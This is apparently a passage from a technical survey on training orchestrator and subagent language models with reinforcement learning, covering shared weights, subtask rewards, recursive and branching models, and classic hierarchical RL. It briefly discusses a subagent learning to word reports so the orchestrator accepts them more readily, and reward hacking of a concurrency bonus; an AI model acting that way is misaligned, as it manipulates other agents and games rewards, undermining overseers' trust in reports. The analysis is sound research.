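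An ablation put the trained model in one role and the original Qwen3-4B in the other. Using the trained model in either role raised item-level F1 by a similar amount, and using it in both worked best. Trained subagents with the original model as orchestrator did better on complete rows and tables than the reverse combination.

The ablation shows that training improved both roles. It doesn't show that training on one role's text improved the other, because both roles contributed to the updates. The subagents may have improved entirely through training on their own text.

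### Memory

Sharing weights saves memory. A 14-billion-parameter model takes 28 GB at two bytes per parameter, not counting optimizer state. Each additional model also needs its own software instance to generate text.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) greatly reduce the memory needed for separate weights. The roles share a frozen network, and each role trains only a small set of added matrices. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 64 has 64 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 524,288 parameters, about 3% of the full matrix. Saving memory is then a weaker reason to train both roles on the same parameters, although switching between adapters complicates serving many users at once.

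### Specialisation and interference

*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used adapters to compare shared and separate weights in 36 training runs across three workflows, three model sizes, and mathematics and coding problems. Every role received the final reward. Separate adapters learned faster in nearly every matched pair of runs and reached a higher peak in most.

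The gap between separate and shared adapters varied widely. In one workflow, three solvers answer a mathematics problem and an aggregator combines their answers. With the 4-billion-parameter model, separate adapters scored 68.2% and a shared adapter scored 59.4%, but with the 0.6-billion-parameter model the scores were 28.5% and 28.3%. In another workflow, an orchestrator plans, three workers solve the problem and a synthesizer writes the answer. There, any lead separate adapters gave the workers did not carry over to the final answer. Each configuration had only one training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

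Part of the gap came from how the update weighted the roles. Zeng and colleagues averaged the loss over the tokens of each output, which gave the aggregator's short outputs a disproportionate share of the shared gradient. If the gradients of individual tokens pointed in unrelated directions, the average gradient over 100 tokens would be about six times as large as the average over 4,000. When they reweighted one shared run by output length, it learned almost as fast as the separate adapters, and its peak was within noise of theirs.

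The reweighted run declined after its peak, as did several runs with separate adapters. When three parallel solvers share an adapter separate from the aggregator's, the solvers' adapter takes three optimizer steps for each one the aggregator's takes, and it can drift. Combining those three steps into one delayed the decline.

Separate weights seem most useful when the roles need different skills. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a coder and a tester based on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Separate models beat a shared one on all three coding benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.1 points. But the shared model did better on OlympiadBench, a mathematics benchmark, scoring 39.6% against 35.2% for the separate models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the tool-using role, which also has to reason, benefited from the reasoning role's data. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the two approaches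 scored the same on that benchmark.

Interference can occur even within a single agent. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, found that the gradients from an agent's reasoning and from its tool calls were nearly at right angles. Using separate adapters for reasoning and tool calls raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks from 33.6% to 39.9%. A single adapter as large as the two combined performed about as well as ordinary shared training, so extra parameters do not explain the gain.

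When the gradients of two objectives are at right angles, a small step along one leaves the other objective unchanged, to a first approximation. The two objectives can still slow each other's progress when the size of the update is limited. If the gradients are equal in size, a step along their sum moves only 1/√2, or about 71%, of its length in the direction of each.

### Evidence that training carries over

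Zeng and colleagues also trained an adapter only on solving problems alone, then used it in every role of an otherwise untrained workflow. In the workflow with three solvers and an aggregator, this raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy in mathematics from 53.0% to 71.0%, above the 68.2% from training the roles together. It also matched or beat training in the workflow with an orchestrator and workers. But solving a problem as one of three workers is much like solving it alone, so the workers may account for most of the gain.

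Zhao and colleagues trained separate weights for two roles in a planning task. The pair succeeded 96% of the time, but only 6% of the time when the researchers swapped the weights between roles. An untrained single agent succeeded 5% of the time. Skill in one role can therefore be nearly useless in another, although training both roles on shared weights might have produced more general skills.

The masking experiments by Li, Yi and colleagues come closest to testing whether a masked loss limits the effects of training to the unmasked behaviour. The researchers trained one model only on its reasoning text, masking its tool calls. They then compared using this model for both reasoning and tool calls with using it only for reasoning while the original model wrote the tool calls. In their equations, a single coefficient represents the difference between these two setups, and it was positive for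 most questions. The reverse experiment, which trained only on tool calls, gave the same pattern.

This suggests that training on one kind of text improved the other, masked kind, although switching between models mid-task may itself have hurt the hybrid. Reasoning and tool calls also share a context, whereas an orchestrator and a subagent have different prompts and see different information.

According to the *Kimi K2.5* technical report, reinforcement learning on visual tasks raised the scores of a much larger model on three text-only benchmarks by 1.7 to 2.2 points. Moonshot attributes the gains partly to better extraction of structured information. The result concerns different kinds of task, not different roles, but it shows that reinforcement learning in one setting can affect performance in another.

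*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) derives that gradients from different tasks interact less under GRPO than under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples. Training one role with GRPO may therefore interfere less with the other, but also improve it less.

### A subtask reward on shared weights

If the subagent has separate weights and is trained on a subtask reward, its update doesn't depend on anything that happens after its report, as derived earlier. With shared weights, g_sub is still independent of those later events, but the subagent's weights are also updated by g_orch, which depends on the final answer.

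Let d be the direction in weight space that makes the subagent more likely to write the thorough report instead of the terse one. For a small update,

change in preference for the thorough report ≈ η × (g_sub · d + g_orch · d)

A subtask reward changes only the first term, and masking the subagent's text sets that term to zero. The second term remains unless the orchestrator's gradient is perpendicular to d.

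In the example about chip makers' directors, the subtask reward pushed the subagent towards the terse report with a gradient of −0.025. Suppose that the orchestrator is meanwhile learning to note conflicts between sources, which raises the final score, and that its gradient towards this habit is +0.05. Suppose also that 80% of this push carries over to the subagent role. These invented numbers give the following total push towards the thorough report:

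| Training of the subagent's text | Separate weights | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask reward | −0.025 | +0.015 |
| Masked | 0 | +0.040 |

The subagent becomes more thorough even though its own reward favours the terse report. With these numbers, this happens whenever more than half of the orchestrator's push toward thoroughness carries over to the subagent.

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) trains one model as both a searcher and a generator that writes the answer, with a different reward for each role. The searcher is rewarded if it finds sufficient evidence and the generator attempts an answer, even a wrong one. When the evidence is sufficient, the generator's reward depends on whether the answer is correct. Training adds the two losses, so the weights that run the searcher also learn from answer correctness,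 which the searcher's reward leaves out.

With shared weights, how orchestrator training affects the subagent depends on what the orchestrator learned. Skill at dividing tasks may have no effect on a subagent that never divides any. A general tendency to secure a correct final answer, or to steer other instances, could affect the subagent's reports. It is unknown whether either tendency transfers in practice.

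A model trained in both roles can learn to behave differently under each role prompt. A subtask reward pushes the subagent to drop a habit carried over from the orchestrator role if the habit lowers the subtask score, but not if it leaves the score unchanged. For example, a subagent could word an accurate report to make the orchestrator more likely to accept it without losing any subtask reward.

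### Frozen in training, updated in deployment

If the developer later runs the final model in both roles, freezing subagents during training corresponds to the masked row in the table. In that case, freezing offers less protection than a subtask reward, because nothing in training counteracts habits that carry over from the orchestrator.

Moonshot says the subagents in its Kimi K2.5 tests were based on K2.5, which could mean the final weights or an earlier checkpoint. Moonshot released a single post-trained checkpoint, so anyone who uses that release for both roles runs the subagents on weights trained with orchestrator rewards.

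Even the frozen checkpoints may have been shaped by rewards for whole tasks, because Moonshot may have saved them partway through reinforcement learning on those tasks.

Researchers could measure the carry-over from orchestrator training to subagents by training only the orchestrator, then running it with two sets of subagents, one on the original checkpoint and the other on the final weights. If both sets received identical assignments, comparing their reports would show how much the training had changed them. If some of those assignments were ones where the subtask score and the final outcome favour different reports, the comparison would also show whether the training had shifted reports towards those that improve the final outcome.

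## Models that branch or call themselves

When the same weights act as both orchestrator and subagent, whether a run involves two agents or one agent working in stages is partly a matter of wording. Some developers train a model to open a side branch for part of a task, or to call itself on part of its input, and describe the result as a single agent, while others describe very similar systems as teams.

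### Context folding

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, gave an agent two extra tools. "Branch" opens a separate working context for a subtask, and "return" closes it and sends a message back to the main thread.

To answer the question about board members, the agent might open a branch to list the chip makers' directors. The branch starts with everything in the main thread so far, plus a written instruction. It can search and read dozens of pages before it returns a short message. The software then removes the branch's steps from the context, keeping only the message, and the main thread continues. Branches run one at a time and cannot open branches of their own.

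The training method, FoldGRPO, compares eight attempts at each task and updates the main thread and the branches together. Each attempt gets a final reward R of 1 or 0. Each token can also get a process reward Q, which scores how the agent worked:

advantage = (R + Q, limited to the range 0 to 1, − mean of R) ÷ standard deviation of R

Q is zero unless one of three penalties applies:

- −1 for the main thread's text if that thread fills more than half the context limit, except for turns that open a branch
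- −0.2 for a whole branch if a small language model judges that it went beyond its subtask
- −1 for any turn with a failed tool call

The limit on R + Q weakens these penalties. In a failed attempt, R is already 0, so a penalty changes nothing. In a successful attempt, a branch that strayed from its subtask receives 0.8 instead of 1. If four of the eight attempts succeed, that branch's advantage is +0.6 instead of +1, so training still reinforces it. The advantage turns negative only when more than 80% of the group succeeds.

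Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, and tested it on web research and software repair:

| Agent | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Folding, untrained | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Folding, ordinary GRPO | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, FoldGRPO | 62.0% | 58.0% |
| One long context, ordinary GRPO | 54.0% | 57.4% |

The folding agent worked within 32,000 tokens at a time, while the long-context agent could use 327,000. The process rewards added 5.3 points on BrowseComp-Plus, which is only eight of the 150 test questions.

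Their effect on behaviour is clearer. On the same benchmark, ordinary GRPO, which uses only the final reward, made the agent more accurate but worse at folding. It lengthened the main thread from about 12,200 to 22,300 tokens and lowered the share of attempts that finished within the context limit from 81% to 74%. FoldGRPO shortened the main thread to about 7,800 tokens and raised that share to 94%.

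Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out in *FoldAct* that a summary, unlike other actions, determines what the agent can read later. When training changes the summaries, it also changes the contexts in which the agent acts. Their method therefore computes separate losses for summary tokens and action tokens.

### Recursive language models

A recursive language model can handle an input too long for its context. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the input as a variable in a Python program. The top-level model, or root, is given only basic facts such as the input's length and opening words. It writes code to inspect parts of the text, and the code can call a language model on each part, for example in a loop over a thousand documents. The results stay in variables until the root uses them.

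The main experiments used prompts alone, with GPT-5 as the root. The calls went to the cheaper GPT-5-mini, so the model was not strictly calling itself. These are scores out of 100 on three benchmarks:

| Set-up | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Input in a variable, no model calls | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
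| Up to three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

In this version of BrowseComp-Plus, each question came with 6 to 11 million tokens of documents, far more than GPT-5 can read at once. Nearly all of the gain on this benchmark came from moving the text out of the context. Calls mattered more on OOLONG, where an answer depends on almost every line of the input, and on OOLONG-Pairs, where it depends on comparing lines.

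Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to imitate the root's turns in successful runs by a larger model, which raised its scores by a median of 28%. They left the calls out of this training because a model answering a call is doing an ordinary language task. They used reinforcement learning only in a smaller experiment, which trained Qwen3-4B to find repeated items in texts of up to 64,000 tokens. The skill carried over to texts of up to a million tokens. They do not say whether the update in that run covered the text written in calls.

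### Recursion trained by reinforcement learning

Many recursive systems still rely on prompts. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), for example, a general prompt states that the parent agent can start fresh agents, and the parent decides how many to use. Prime Intellect, which runs a model-training platform, considers recursive language models the most flexible form of context folding and has made training them end to end a focus of its research.

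*Recursive Agent Optimization* already trains every level. One model can launch copies of itself, which can launch further copies, and each copy's reward depends on its own task:

reward = success on its own task + λ × share of its immediate children that succeeded

The second term encourages delegation early in training, and λ was 0 in experiments where the model already delegated enough. On DeepDive, a web research benchmark, the recursive agent answered 40% of 50 test questions, compared with 24% for a single agent. It was 18 times slower on the questions that both answered, because most of its subtasks depended on earlier ones and could not run in parallel.

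Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, replaced the pass-or-fail score for each child with a graded one. Their method, SERA, has the parent write a weighted list of success criteria before the child starts. The same model later scores the child against that list. The root's reward is the final outcome.

The baseline for every instance is the average final outcome of other attempts at the whole task. Suppose a child scores 0.8, the whole attempt fails, and the other attempts averaged 0.25. The child's advantage is then +0.55, and the root's is −0.25.

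SERA also rewards the words that define a delegated task. Their reward is the final outcome multiplied by the share of the run's undelegated subtasks that lie beneath that delegation. If a run ends with four such subtasks and one delegation covers three of them, its wording receives 0.75 when the whole run succeeds and nothing when it fails. When a child delegates further, its work on the subtask therefore receives the child's own score, while the words it uses to delegate also receive a reward that depends on the final outcome.

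With a 4-billion-parameter model, SERA succeeded on 65.1% of tasks in TextWorld-Sync, a text game that requires coordination, compared with 51.9% for *Recursive Agent Optimization*. On a crafting benchmark, the figures were 74.3% and 68.9%.

Lyu and colleagues argue that learning to write good criteria also makes the model better at solving subtasks, because the weights are shared. Their ablation only partly supports this. Training the model to write criteria without using them as rewards raised success from 68.9% to 72.5% on the crafting benchmark but lowered it from 51.9% to 45.6% on TextWorld-Sync. Much of SERA's gain on TextWorld-Sync probably came from better rewards.

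### Fork-and-join reasoning

Other methods split up a model's reasoning instead of its tool use. In *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a parent thread can "spawn" several child threads that run at the same time. Each child sees only the message its parent passes to it, and ends with a "join", which returns a solution if the child found one. The parent resumes when all the children have finished.

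Pan and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. They first trained it to imitate 500,000 search records, then used GRPO to train it in both the parent and child threads. The only reward was for a correct final solution, so a child's text could earn credit only through the parent's answer.

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4%, while the average number of child threads rose from 6.1 to 8.2. When Pan and colleagues made the model use ten threads, accuracy was 83.2% before this training and 83.3% after it. The gain therefore came almost entirely from the parent starting more children. Although the shared reward also covered the children's text, neither the parent's instructions nor the children's searches measurably improved.

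AsyncThink, from *The Era of Agentic Organization* (Chi, Dong and colleagues, 2025), lets the parent keep reasoning while its children work. An organizer "forks" a question to a worker and later "joins" to collect the result, waiting if the worker has not finished. Both roles run on the same model. The reward for a run is

reward = accuracy + λ × concurrency

where the concurrency term rises with the average number of active workers, up to a cap that limits reward hacking. A run in which the organizer makes a format error gets a fixed penalty score instead. GRPO compares whole runs, and every token that the organizer or a worker wrote gets the same advantage. The update masks the workers' results where they appear in the organizer's context.

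On a harder version of Countdown that requires four different solutions, AsyncThink found all four in 89.0% of cases, compared with 68.6% and 70.5% for two baselines that did not delegate. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, it matched the accuracy of independent parallel attempts (38.7%) with 28% fewer steps on the longest path. Without the concurrency reward, accuracy on Countdown fell to 85.3% and the longest path grew by 38%.

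### Does it matter whether a branch counts as an agent?

Four facts determine how training treats a branch: what context it sees, whether the update includes its tokens, which reward multiplies them, and whether the branch ends before the score arrives. For a given set of weights, the branch contributes

u × A × [sum over its tokens of ∇ log π(token | visible context)]

Here u is 1 if the update includes the branch's tokens and 0 otherwise, and A is the advantage calculated from the reward. Later events can affect A only if they happen before the score is assigned. The expression is the same whether the software opened a branch or launched a subagent.

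Suppose a branch and a separately launched subagent receive the same text and the same request to list the chip makers' directors. Because they run on the same weights, they are equally likely to write the thorough report, so a given reward produces the same average update for both.

During training, FoldGRPO's software builds a separate context for each branch, just as it would for a subagent. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) also describes a recursive run in two equivalent ways, as a single complete sequence and as a stack of contexts in which the model reads only the top one.

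The designs differ in the four facts as follows:

| Design | Context the branch sees | Tokens updated? | Reward | Ends before the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context folding with FoldGRPO | Main thread so far, plus an instruction | Yes | Final outcome, with penalties | Yes |
| Adaptive Parallel Reasoning | Parent's message | Yes | Final outcome | Yes |
| AsyncThink | Role prompt and question | Yes | Final outcome, plus concurrency | Yes |
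| Recursive Qwen3-8B | Text passed by the root | No | None | Not applicable |
| *Recursive Agent Optimization* | Assigned task and any data passed with it | Yes | Success on its own task, plus any delegation bonus | No, the score covers only work up to its end |
| SERA | Assigned task | Yes | Score on the parent's criteria, plus a final-outcome reward for delegating | Only for the delegation reward |

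The published labels don't reliably reflect these facts. Chi and colleagues describe AsyncThink as a way for a model to organize its internal thinking, while the MATPO and WideSeek-R1 papers describe their methods as multi-agent systems. In all three, a fresh context receives a subtask and ends before the final result exists, the update includes the text it wrote, and the reward depends mainly on that final result. *Recursive Agent Optimization* and AsyncThink both use one model throughout, but only AsyncThink uses what happens after a branch ends to train that branch.

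Folding differs most clearly from the other methods in the context a branch has. A folded branch has read the user's question and the main thread's findings, so it can adapt its report to the wider task. Sun and colleagues note that their branches otherwise resemble subagents that the main agent creates as needed. When they trained a version with parallel branches, it read more pages (110 instead of 80) but scored about the same (61.3% instead of 62.0%).

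In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, changing only the reward made a 10-point difference in success on the crafting benchmark. After 100 updates, success was 79% when every child got the root's reward and 89% with separate scores.

Two designs that match on all four facts can still train differently if they average the updates differently. *Recursive Agent Optimization* gives each level of the tree equal total weight, so that many children do not outweigh the root. Without this weighting, success with separate scores fell from 89% to 75%, a larger drop than copying the root's reward to every child caused.

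## Manager and worker rewards in hierarchical reinforcement learning

Researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning were choosing between shared and separate rewards long before language models could delegate tasks. In this field, a manager sets subgoals and a worker tries to reach them, much as an orchestrator assigns subtasks to a subagent. Most of this work concerns mazes, video games and simulated robots, where researchers can calculate exactly how much a separate reward helps and hurts.

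### Rewarding obedience

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) separates manager and worker rewards completely. Its system has several levels of managers, each of which sets tasks for the level below and rewards or punishes it. Only the lowest level acts in the world.

Under their first rule, reward hiding, a manager rewards a sub-manager for achieving its subgoal, whether or not this helps with the manager's own task. A sub-manager that misses its subgoal earns no reward, even if its actions complete the manager's task. The lower levels can therefore learn useful skills early in training, when the managers still choose poor subgoals and the whole task rarely succeeds. In the example about board members, a subagent that lists the chip makers' directors as asked would earn its full reward even if the orchestrator should have asked about a different industry.

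The second rule, information hiding, applies in both directions. A sub-manager does not know what task its manager was given, and a higher manager does not see how the levels below carried out its command. A subagent that reads only its assignment and returns only a report works under similar limits.

Dayan and Hinton tested the system on a maze of 32 by 32 squares with a hidden goal. They divided the maze into quarters, divided each quarter again, and so on, assigning a manager to each area. A manager could order a move to a neighbouring area or a search of the current one. Each level learned to estimate the path length after each command, and updated these estimates only when the levels below had done what it ordered.

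Dayan and Hinton compared the feudal system with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each state. The feudal system started more slowly because many of its early moves did not carry out the command, but it later learned to reach the goal much faster. The same pattern appeared after they moved the goal, since the lower levels had already learned to get around the maze. They made little effort to tune the learning settings, so the size of the difference means little.

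They also acknowledged drawbacks. Each sub-manager has to learn to carry out every command, including useless ones, and it can miss shortcuts because it isn't given the wider task. A high-level manager observes only which area the agent is in, although what happens next may depend on the exact square. Some tasks can't be solved without that detail.

### The two-door problem

A worker that performs its subtask perfectly can still make the whole task worse. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, gave this problem a precise form. In MAXQ, a programmer divides a task into subtasks and specifies when each one ends. The value of starting a subtask then has two parts:

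value of starting a subtask = expected reward during the subtask + expected reward after it ends

In one of Dietterich's examples, a taxi loses one point for every action and gains 20 for delivering a passenger. Collecting the passenger takes two actions, so it is worth −2. Delivering them takes eight, so it is worth 20 − 8 = 12, which brings the total to 10. The parent task's policy uses both values to choose what to do next, but the policy for collecting the passenger learns only from the first.

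A policy is recursively optimal if it solves each subtask as well as possible by that subtask's own reward, given how the subtasks below it behave. It is hierarchically optimal if it earns the most total reward of any policy the hierarchy allows. Dietterich proved that MAXQ's learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy, which may not be hierarchically optimal.

Dietterich illustrated the difference with a robot that has to leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room. Each step costs one point. With invented step counts, the choice might look like this:

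| Door | Steps to leave the room | Steps from door to goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Far | 5 | 4 | 9 |

A worker rewarded only for leaving the room quickly takes the near door, because a reward of −2 is better than −5. This is recursively optimal, but the whole trip takes 12 steps. The hierarchically optimal choice is the far door, which saves three steps. More training on the same reward would not help, because the worker already receives the highest reward it can. A shared reward for the whole trip would favour the far door.

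The programmer can also correct the subtask reward by adding a score for the door where the worker ends up. If the near door scores −10 and the far door −4, the worker's totals become −12 and −9, and it takes the far door. A rough guess at these scores is not always good enough. From this starting point, any bonus of more than three points for the far door leads to the right choice. But where the far door is five steps further away than the near one, a bonus of four would wrongly send the worker through the near door, since the true difference is six.

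Setting the right scores for the end of a subtask requires estimating the value of everything that follows. Dietterich describes an earlier method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses, solves the whole problem, replaces the guesses with the learned values and repeats. The worker still receives its reward at the door, but that reward now reflects the value of the rest of the trip. A reward at the end of a subtask therefore makes training myopic only if it leaves out the value of what happens next.

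### What a separate reward gains

Dietterich still preferred recursive optimality in most cases because it lets a worker ignore the wider task. A policy for leaving a room by the nearest door does not depend on where the goal is, so the system can learn it once and reuse it. In the taxi task, leaving out irrelevant information reduced the number of values to learn to 632, compared with 3,000 for ordinary Q-learning.

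In a version of the task with unreliable steering and passengers who sometimes changed their destination, MAXQ reached the best score its hierarchy allowed after about 40,000 steps, roughly half as many as ordinary Q-learning needed. When Dietterich made every subtask keep all the information, MAXQ learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning, so dividing the task did not speed up learning unless subtasks could also ignore some of the information.

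A poorly defined subtask can cause worse problems than a detour. Suppose the second room's subtask counts as complete when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most positions, the shortest way to complete it is to go back through a door. The robot then moves between the rooms forever, completing one subtask after another.

Some penalties should also go to a different level from the one that triggers them. Dietterich considers a taxi that loses 20 points if it runs out of fuel. A navigation subtask that ignores the fuel gauge cannot predict this penalty, so he has the programmer assign it to the top-level task, which decides when to refuel. By the same reasoning, a developer might penalize the orchestrator rather than its subagents for exceeding a total budget that only the orchestrator can see.

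Dietterich noted that Dayan and Hinton's algorithm does not converge to a well-defined optimal policy. Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, have since proved that a two-level version does converge under certain conditions. These include finite sets of states and actions, and different learning speeds for the two levels. The algorithm converges to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither level could earn more of its own reward by changing its behaviour alone.

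Such an equilibrium can still be a poor solution. If a manager's only command is "leave the room", the manager and a worker that uses the near door are in equilibrium, but the trip takes 12 steps. A manager that can also order "leave by the far door" could cut the trip to nine steps, even though the worker is still rewarded only for reaching the door.

### FeUdal Networks

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the feudal idea to neural networks that play video games. Their manager has no fixed list of commands. It learns its own compact representation of the game's state and sets a direction in which that state should change. The worker earns an intrinsic reward, meaning one that the system generates itself, for moving in that direction:

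intrinsic reward = average over the last c steps of cos(change in state since that step, direction set at that step)

In the experiments, c was 10. The cosine is 1 when the state moves exactly in the chosen direction, 0 when it moves at right angles to it and −1 when it moves the opposite way, regardless of how far it moves. For example, if the manager chooses east and the state moves three units east and four north, the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6.

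The manager learns only from the game's score. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose not to pass gradients from the worker's actions back to the manager. They argue that if both modules were trained as one network in this way, the goals would lose their meaning and become ordinary internal variables.

They relaxed reward hiding for the worker, which maximises

game reward + α × intrinsic reward

where α sets how much obedience counts. Suppose that following the manager's direction exactly earns an intrinsic reward of 1 and no points, while a detour earns an intrinsic reward of 0.6 and 0.3 points. With α = 1, obedience wins by 1 to 0.9. With α = 0.5, the detour wins by 0.6 to 0.5.

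When Vezhnevets and colleagues trained the worker on the intrinsic reward alone, the system did worse than with both rewards, though better than the other variants in that comparison. Rewarding the worker partly for the final outcome therefore helped, but the best weighting, set by α, differed between games. M-GRPO similarly gives a language model subagent credit for both its subtask and the final answer.

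The two levels can also have different horizons. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, the discount factor was 0.99 for the worker and 0.999 for the manager. A discount factor of γ gives an effective horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so the worker's horizon was about 100 steps and the manager's about 1,000. The manager-worker system solved the first room in under 200 million steps, while a single recurrent network took more than 300 million. The two systems also differed in architecture, so the rewards may explain only part of the gap.

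### Several workers at once

Strict reward hiding has also outperformed a shared reward. In *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Ahilan and Dayan (2019) extended the feudal approach to several workers acting at the same time, with only the manager receiving the reward for the whole task. In one experiment, only the speaker knew which of 12 landmarks was the target, and only the listener could move. Under the usual shared reward, both would receive more reward the closer the listener was to the target. Ahilan and Dayan instead rewarded the listener for approaching whichever landmark the speaker named.

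This worked substantially better than two methods trained on the shared reward, and the speaker learned to name the correct landmark every time. With a shared reward, a listener that follows the message perfectly gets a poor score whenever the speaker names the wrong landmark, so it struggles to learn what the messages mean. The task suits reward hiding because the speaker only needs the listener to reach the named landmark, so the two-door problem does not arise. Ahilan and Dayan also trained the listener first, for a tenth of the run, and held each message fixed for eight steps, so the methods differed in more than their rewards.

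### HIRO and the changing worker

When a manager and a worker train together, each has to adapt to the other's changing behavior, as do an orchestrator and its subagents when they are co-trained. This problem matters most for methods that reuse saved experience, as many robotics methods do to reduce the number of trials they need. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) addressed it with a system called HIRO.

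HIRO's manager sets a goal every few steps as a desired change in a simulated robot's position and posture. The worker's reward is the negative of its distance from that goal. Suppose that early in training the manager sets a goal of moving five metres east, and the worker moves only two. The saved record then pairs a five-metre goal with a two-metre move. Once the worker has improved, the same goal produces a different result, so the manager would learn the wrong outcome for that goal if trained on the old record.

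HIRO keeps the worker's recorded actions but changes the recorded goal, looking for the one that would make the current worker most likely to take those actions. In this example, the new goal might be "two metres east", so the record would accurately describe what the current worker does. To keep the search manageable, HIRO compares only ten candidates: the original goal, the change that actually occurred and eight random goals close to that change.

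HIRO succeeded in 99% of attempts at a maze, 92% at a task that required pushing a block aside and 66% at one that required using a block as a bridge. Training without relabelling could also do quite well, but relabelling clearly helped on the two tasks with blocks. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) later found that, on a similar maze, HIRO's relabelling worked better than a hindsight method based on the results the worker actually achieved.

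Nachum and colleagues also tried training the worker first and then freezing it, which keeps the manager's records accurate. Freezing hurt performance on the harder navigation tasks, where the worker needed new skills as the robot reached new parts of the environment. On a simpler task of gathering apples and avoiding bombs, the worker's existing skills were enough, and freezing beat the full HIRO method. Zhang describes freezing subagents as the most common arrangement for training language model orchestrators.

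### Which lessons apply to language models

Several of these methods have to teach workers what commands mean, a problem that language models mostly don't have. Dayan and Hinton's sub-managers start without knowing what a command means and learn it only from rewards. A language model subagent can usually follow a written instruction before this training begins, so it has less need for a separate reward to teach it this. HIRO's results suggest that this is a large advantage. When Nachum and colleagues replaced its goals, which had a fixed physical meaning, with goals in a learned representation like that of FeUdal Networks, success on all three navigation tasks fell to zero.

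Written subgoals can also solve some two-door problems without changing the subagent's reward. For example, an orchestrator can ask a subagent to name the chip makers' directors and report any conflict between sources. A grader that checks the whole assignment would favour the thorough report. This works only if the orchestrator can predict what it will need, just as the manager in the maze must be able to tell which door is better.

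Information hiding is also weaker in language models. Dayan and Hinton's sub-managers cannot work out the wider task from a command such as "move south", but a subagent asked for a list of company directors may guess why someone wants it.

Scoring a written subgoal is harder than measuring a robot's distance from a target. *Multi²* (2026), which trains a language model planner and executor, avoids this problem by using text games in which software can check progress. In a crafting game, for example, the executor earns an extra reward for completing the next step of a recipe. Software cannot check a subtask such as "find out why this director resigned" as easily.

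HIRO's relabelling is less useful for language models trained with GRPO, which normally learns from newly generated attempts rather than from a large store of old ones. The orchestrator still has to adapt when its subagents improve during co-training.

Feudal methods also give little guidance on how many workers to use. Dayan and Hinton's system has one active sub-manager at each level, FeUdal Networks and HIRO have a single worker, and Ahilan and Dayan fix each agent's position in advance. A language model orchestrator chooses the number for each task, and models trained with *Recursive Agent Optimization* can delegate through up to ten levels. The orchestrator has to learn when another subagent helps enough to justify the extra computation, which a fixed hierarchy does not require.

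The older methods also keep the two levels more separate. MAXQ stores separate values for each subtask. Ahilan and Dayan share weights among identical workers, but not between the manager and the workers. FeUdal Networks share only the part that processes the screen image. When one language model fills both roles, reward hiding is incomplete because the orchestrator's updates also change the subagent.

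*HiPER* (2026) trains a single language model to decide when to change subgoals, write each new subgoal and choose the actions that pursue it. It calculates separate advantages for subgoals and actions. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026), which uses the same calculation, the advantage for an action includes an estimate of the reward still to come after the subgoal ends, so the horizon for actions extends beyond the current subgoal. If that estimate were accurate, the robot in the two-door example would learn to take the far door.

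## Rewarding language model subagents for their own subtask

The score for a subagent's report can come from a check against a known answer, a model that reads the report, the orchestrator, or a scorer trained for each role.

### Checking an intermediate answer

The most reliable scores come from intermediate answers that software can check. In *MarsRL*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) trained one model to play three roles in solving competition mathematics problems. A solver proposes a solution, a verifier looks for errors, and a corrector revises the solution if the verifier reports any. The solver and corrector each earn a positive reward when their solution matches the reference answer, and the verifier earns one when its verdict is right.

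Liu, Du and colleagues illustrate why they separated the rewards with a case in which the solver is right, the verifier wrongly reports an error, and the corrector still returns the right answer. A shared outcome reward would reinforce the verifier's mistake, while MarsRL penalises it.

Each agent's output can be scored as soon as that agent finishes, so training can use it without waiting for the rest of the attempt, which can contain five outputs of up to 64,000 tokens each. Comparing outputs for the same subtask also takes little compute. The model writes eight solutions to a problem, then eight verdicts on each of two of those solutions, and so on. M-GRPO's baseline, in contrast, mixes runs on different subtasks.

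The results with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two sets of competition problems were as follows:

| Roles trained | AIME 2025, solver alone | AIME 2025, full system | BeyondAIME, solver alone | BeyondAIME, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 85.6% | 64.9% | 63.3% |
| Solver | 89.5% | 90.8% | 67.3% | 66.0% |
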